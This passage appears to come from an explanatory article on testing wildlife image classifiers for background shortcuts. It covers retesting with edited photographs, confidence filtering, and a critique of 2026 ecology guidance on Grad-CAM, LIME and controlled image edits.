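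After any repair, the biologist should repeat the original test on photographs not used in the retraining. Suppose adding water now changes the network's prediction to "mallard" in 14 of 100 photographs, and adding unrelated land does so in 8 of another 100. The difference has fallen from 53 points to 6, with a 95% interval from about −3 to 15. The shortcut is much weaker, but an effect of 15 points is still possible. To narrow the interval to 5 points on either side, she would need about 300 photographs in each group. She should also check unedited photographs and accuracy at new locations, in case the network has only learned to ignore pasted water.

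If the repair is not enough, people can review the uncertain cases. Inoshita and colleagues raised accuracy in Wakayama from 59.3% to 81.5% by accepting only the half of predictions with the highest confidence. Filtering by confidence is less useful against a strong shortcut, which can lead a classifier to assign high confidence to wrong predictions.

### The June 2026 guidance for ecologists

Bent and colleagues published the most detailed recommendations so far for using these methods in ecology. For image classifiers, they match each question to a method:

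| Question | Recommended method |
|---|---|
| Why did the model choose this species? | Grad-CAM and its relatives |
| Why is this prediction borderline or wrong? | LIME |
| What patterns does the model rely on across the data? | Grad-CAM-type maps combined over many images |
| When does classification fail? | Edited images |
| Which training data caused this prediction? | Influential training examples |

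They also recommend measuring how much of each map falls inside the animal's outline or bounding box, and counting how often predictions in a test set change after masking the animal, replacing the background or adjusting the brightness. Ecologists should review the results, and explanations should not replace tests at other sites or in other seasons.

The advice to count changes over a whole test set is the most valuable part, because it measures the effect instead of relying on a few striking pictures. Restricting LIME to doubtful predictions is harder to justify, because a classifier that uses a shortcut can be right and confident on most of its test images. A biologist who explains only the borderline cases and mistakes may never see a LIME map of the others. It would be better to also explain a random sample of confident, correct predictions.

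The list of edits also needs controls. Without a harmless edit of the same size and kind for comparison, a team can't tell how many predictions changed because of the background and how many changed because of the editing itself. The guidance gives no threshold for how large a change is concerning, though a single threshold is unlikely to suit every use. A team can set its own before testing, based on how many wrong identifications would be acceptable in its survey.

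The seal example in the guidance comes from the same group's earlier work at a single site. It repeats the inference that if a detection disappears when the seal is removed, this is evidence against reliance on context. Another example shows how a map could lead to a better test. For a model that outlines whales in drone images, LIME gave some weight to the disturbed water around one whale, and Bent and colleagues note that the model may depend on it. Researchers could test for this dependence by smoothing that water without changing the whale, then applying the same amount of smoothing elsewhere as a control.
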